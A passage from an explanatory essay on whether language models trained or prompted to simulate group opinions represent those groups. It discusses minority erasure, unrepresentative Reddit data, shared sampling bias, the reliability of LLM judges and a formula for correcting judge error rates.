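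Minorities within a group can disappear from a model's answers even when the category is reasonable. Training on majority answers removes them by design, and persona prompts can have a similar effect. Under the prompt for liberals, Phi-3 Mini gave the same answer all 500 times on 17 of the 193 questions, while OpinionGPT's liberal model did so on 6. *Should you use LLMs to simulate opinions?* (2025) cites earlier work finding that simulations misrepresent minorities and understate differences within groups. OpinionGPT, however, often overstated how much people in a group disagree.

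The people who supplied the opinions may not represent their groups. Reddit's users tend to be young, and the forums used to train OpinionGPT are mostly in English. A Jordanian who answers questions in English on r/AskMiddleEast may not be typical of Jordanians. OpinionGPT matched Middle Easterners and old people less well than other groups, and Williams and colleagues suggest that this may be because Reddit covers those groups poorly.

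Their test could at least reveal the problem, because the survey answers came from different people. If the town's developer recruits 2,000 residents through social media, trains on some of their answers and tests on the rest, any bias in the sample affects both the training and the test. The model could score very well and still be wrong about the older residents who never saw the advertisement. To detect this, the developer would need answers from a separate, properly drawn sample of the town. Suh and colleagues partly did this by testing on another organisation's survey.

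### Who should judge the replies?

None of the training experiments described above had members of a group judge whether a chatbot expressed the group's views in conversation, though they are the obvious people to ask. Participants in PRISM-X said which written replies they liked, not which ones expressed their views. Most of the other experiments with written replies used a language model as the judge.

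A model can reliably label whether a reply agrees or disagrees with a statement. When Röttger and colleagues used GPT-4 for this, its labels matched human labels on 99 to 100 per cent of the sample they checked. It is harder to judge whether a reply expresses the views of a group such as evangelical Protestants, because the reply can reach the group's conclusion for reasons its members would reject.

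The usual check on a judge may not detect this. Occhipinti and colleagues point out that researchers normally compare a judge with one average or majority label for all raters. When groups disagree, a judge can match that label and still differ from every group. *AltRA-Test* (2026) illustrates the risk by simulating ten raters split into a larger and a smaller group with different opinions. A model judge that followed the larger group usually passed the test for replacing human raters. One that followed the smaller group rarely passed when the larger group dominated, even if it was more consistent than the human raters.

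If researchers know how often a judge makes mistakes, they can partly correct for them. Einwiller and colleagues use the formula

true share = (judged share − false positive rate) / (true positive rate − false positive rate).

Suppose a judge correctly identifies 90 per cent of the replies that take a group's side but also wrongly counts 20 per cent of the others. If it counts 48 per cent of one model's replies and 34 per cent of another's as taking the group's side, the corrected shares are (0.48 − 0.20)/0.70, or 40 per cent, and (0.34 − 0.20)/0.70, or 20 per cent. The judge's errors had reduced a 20-point difference to 14 points. This correction works only if the judge's error rates are the same for both models. If one model writes more bluntly and the judge mistakes bluntness for conviction, the corrected difference will still be wrong.

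In a better test, two matched models would write replies to questions on which groups A and B disagree, without naming either group. Members of A would then say whether each reply expresses what they think, without knowing which model wrote it. The own-group advantage would be the difference between the two models' shares of yes answers.

The researchers would also need to estimate the highest realistic score. If 55 per cent of A's members hold the majority opinion, even a perfect statement of it would express the views of only 55 per cent of the judges. The researchers could have the judges rate replies written by members of A to see how well someone who shares the group's outlook would score.

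Comparing the result with the same models' benchmark scores would show how far to trust the benchmark. For example, the model trained on A might lead by 20 points on multiple-choice questions. If it led by about as much when A's members judged its replies, the benchmark would have measured a change that the group could recognise. If the lead disappeared when members read the replies, training would mainly have taught the model to answer surveys.
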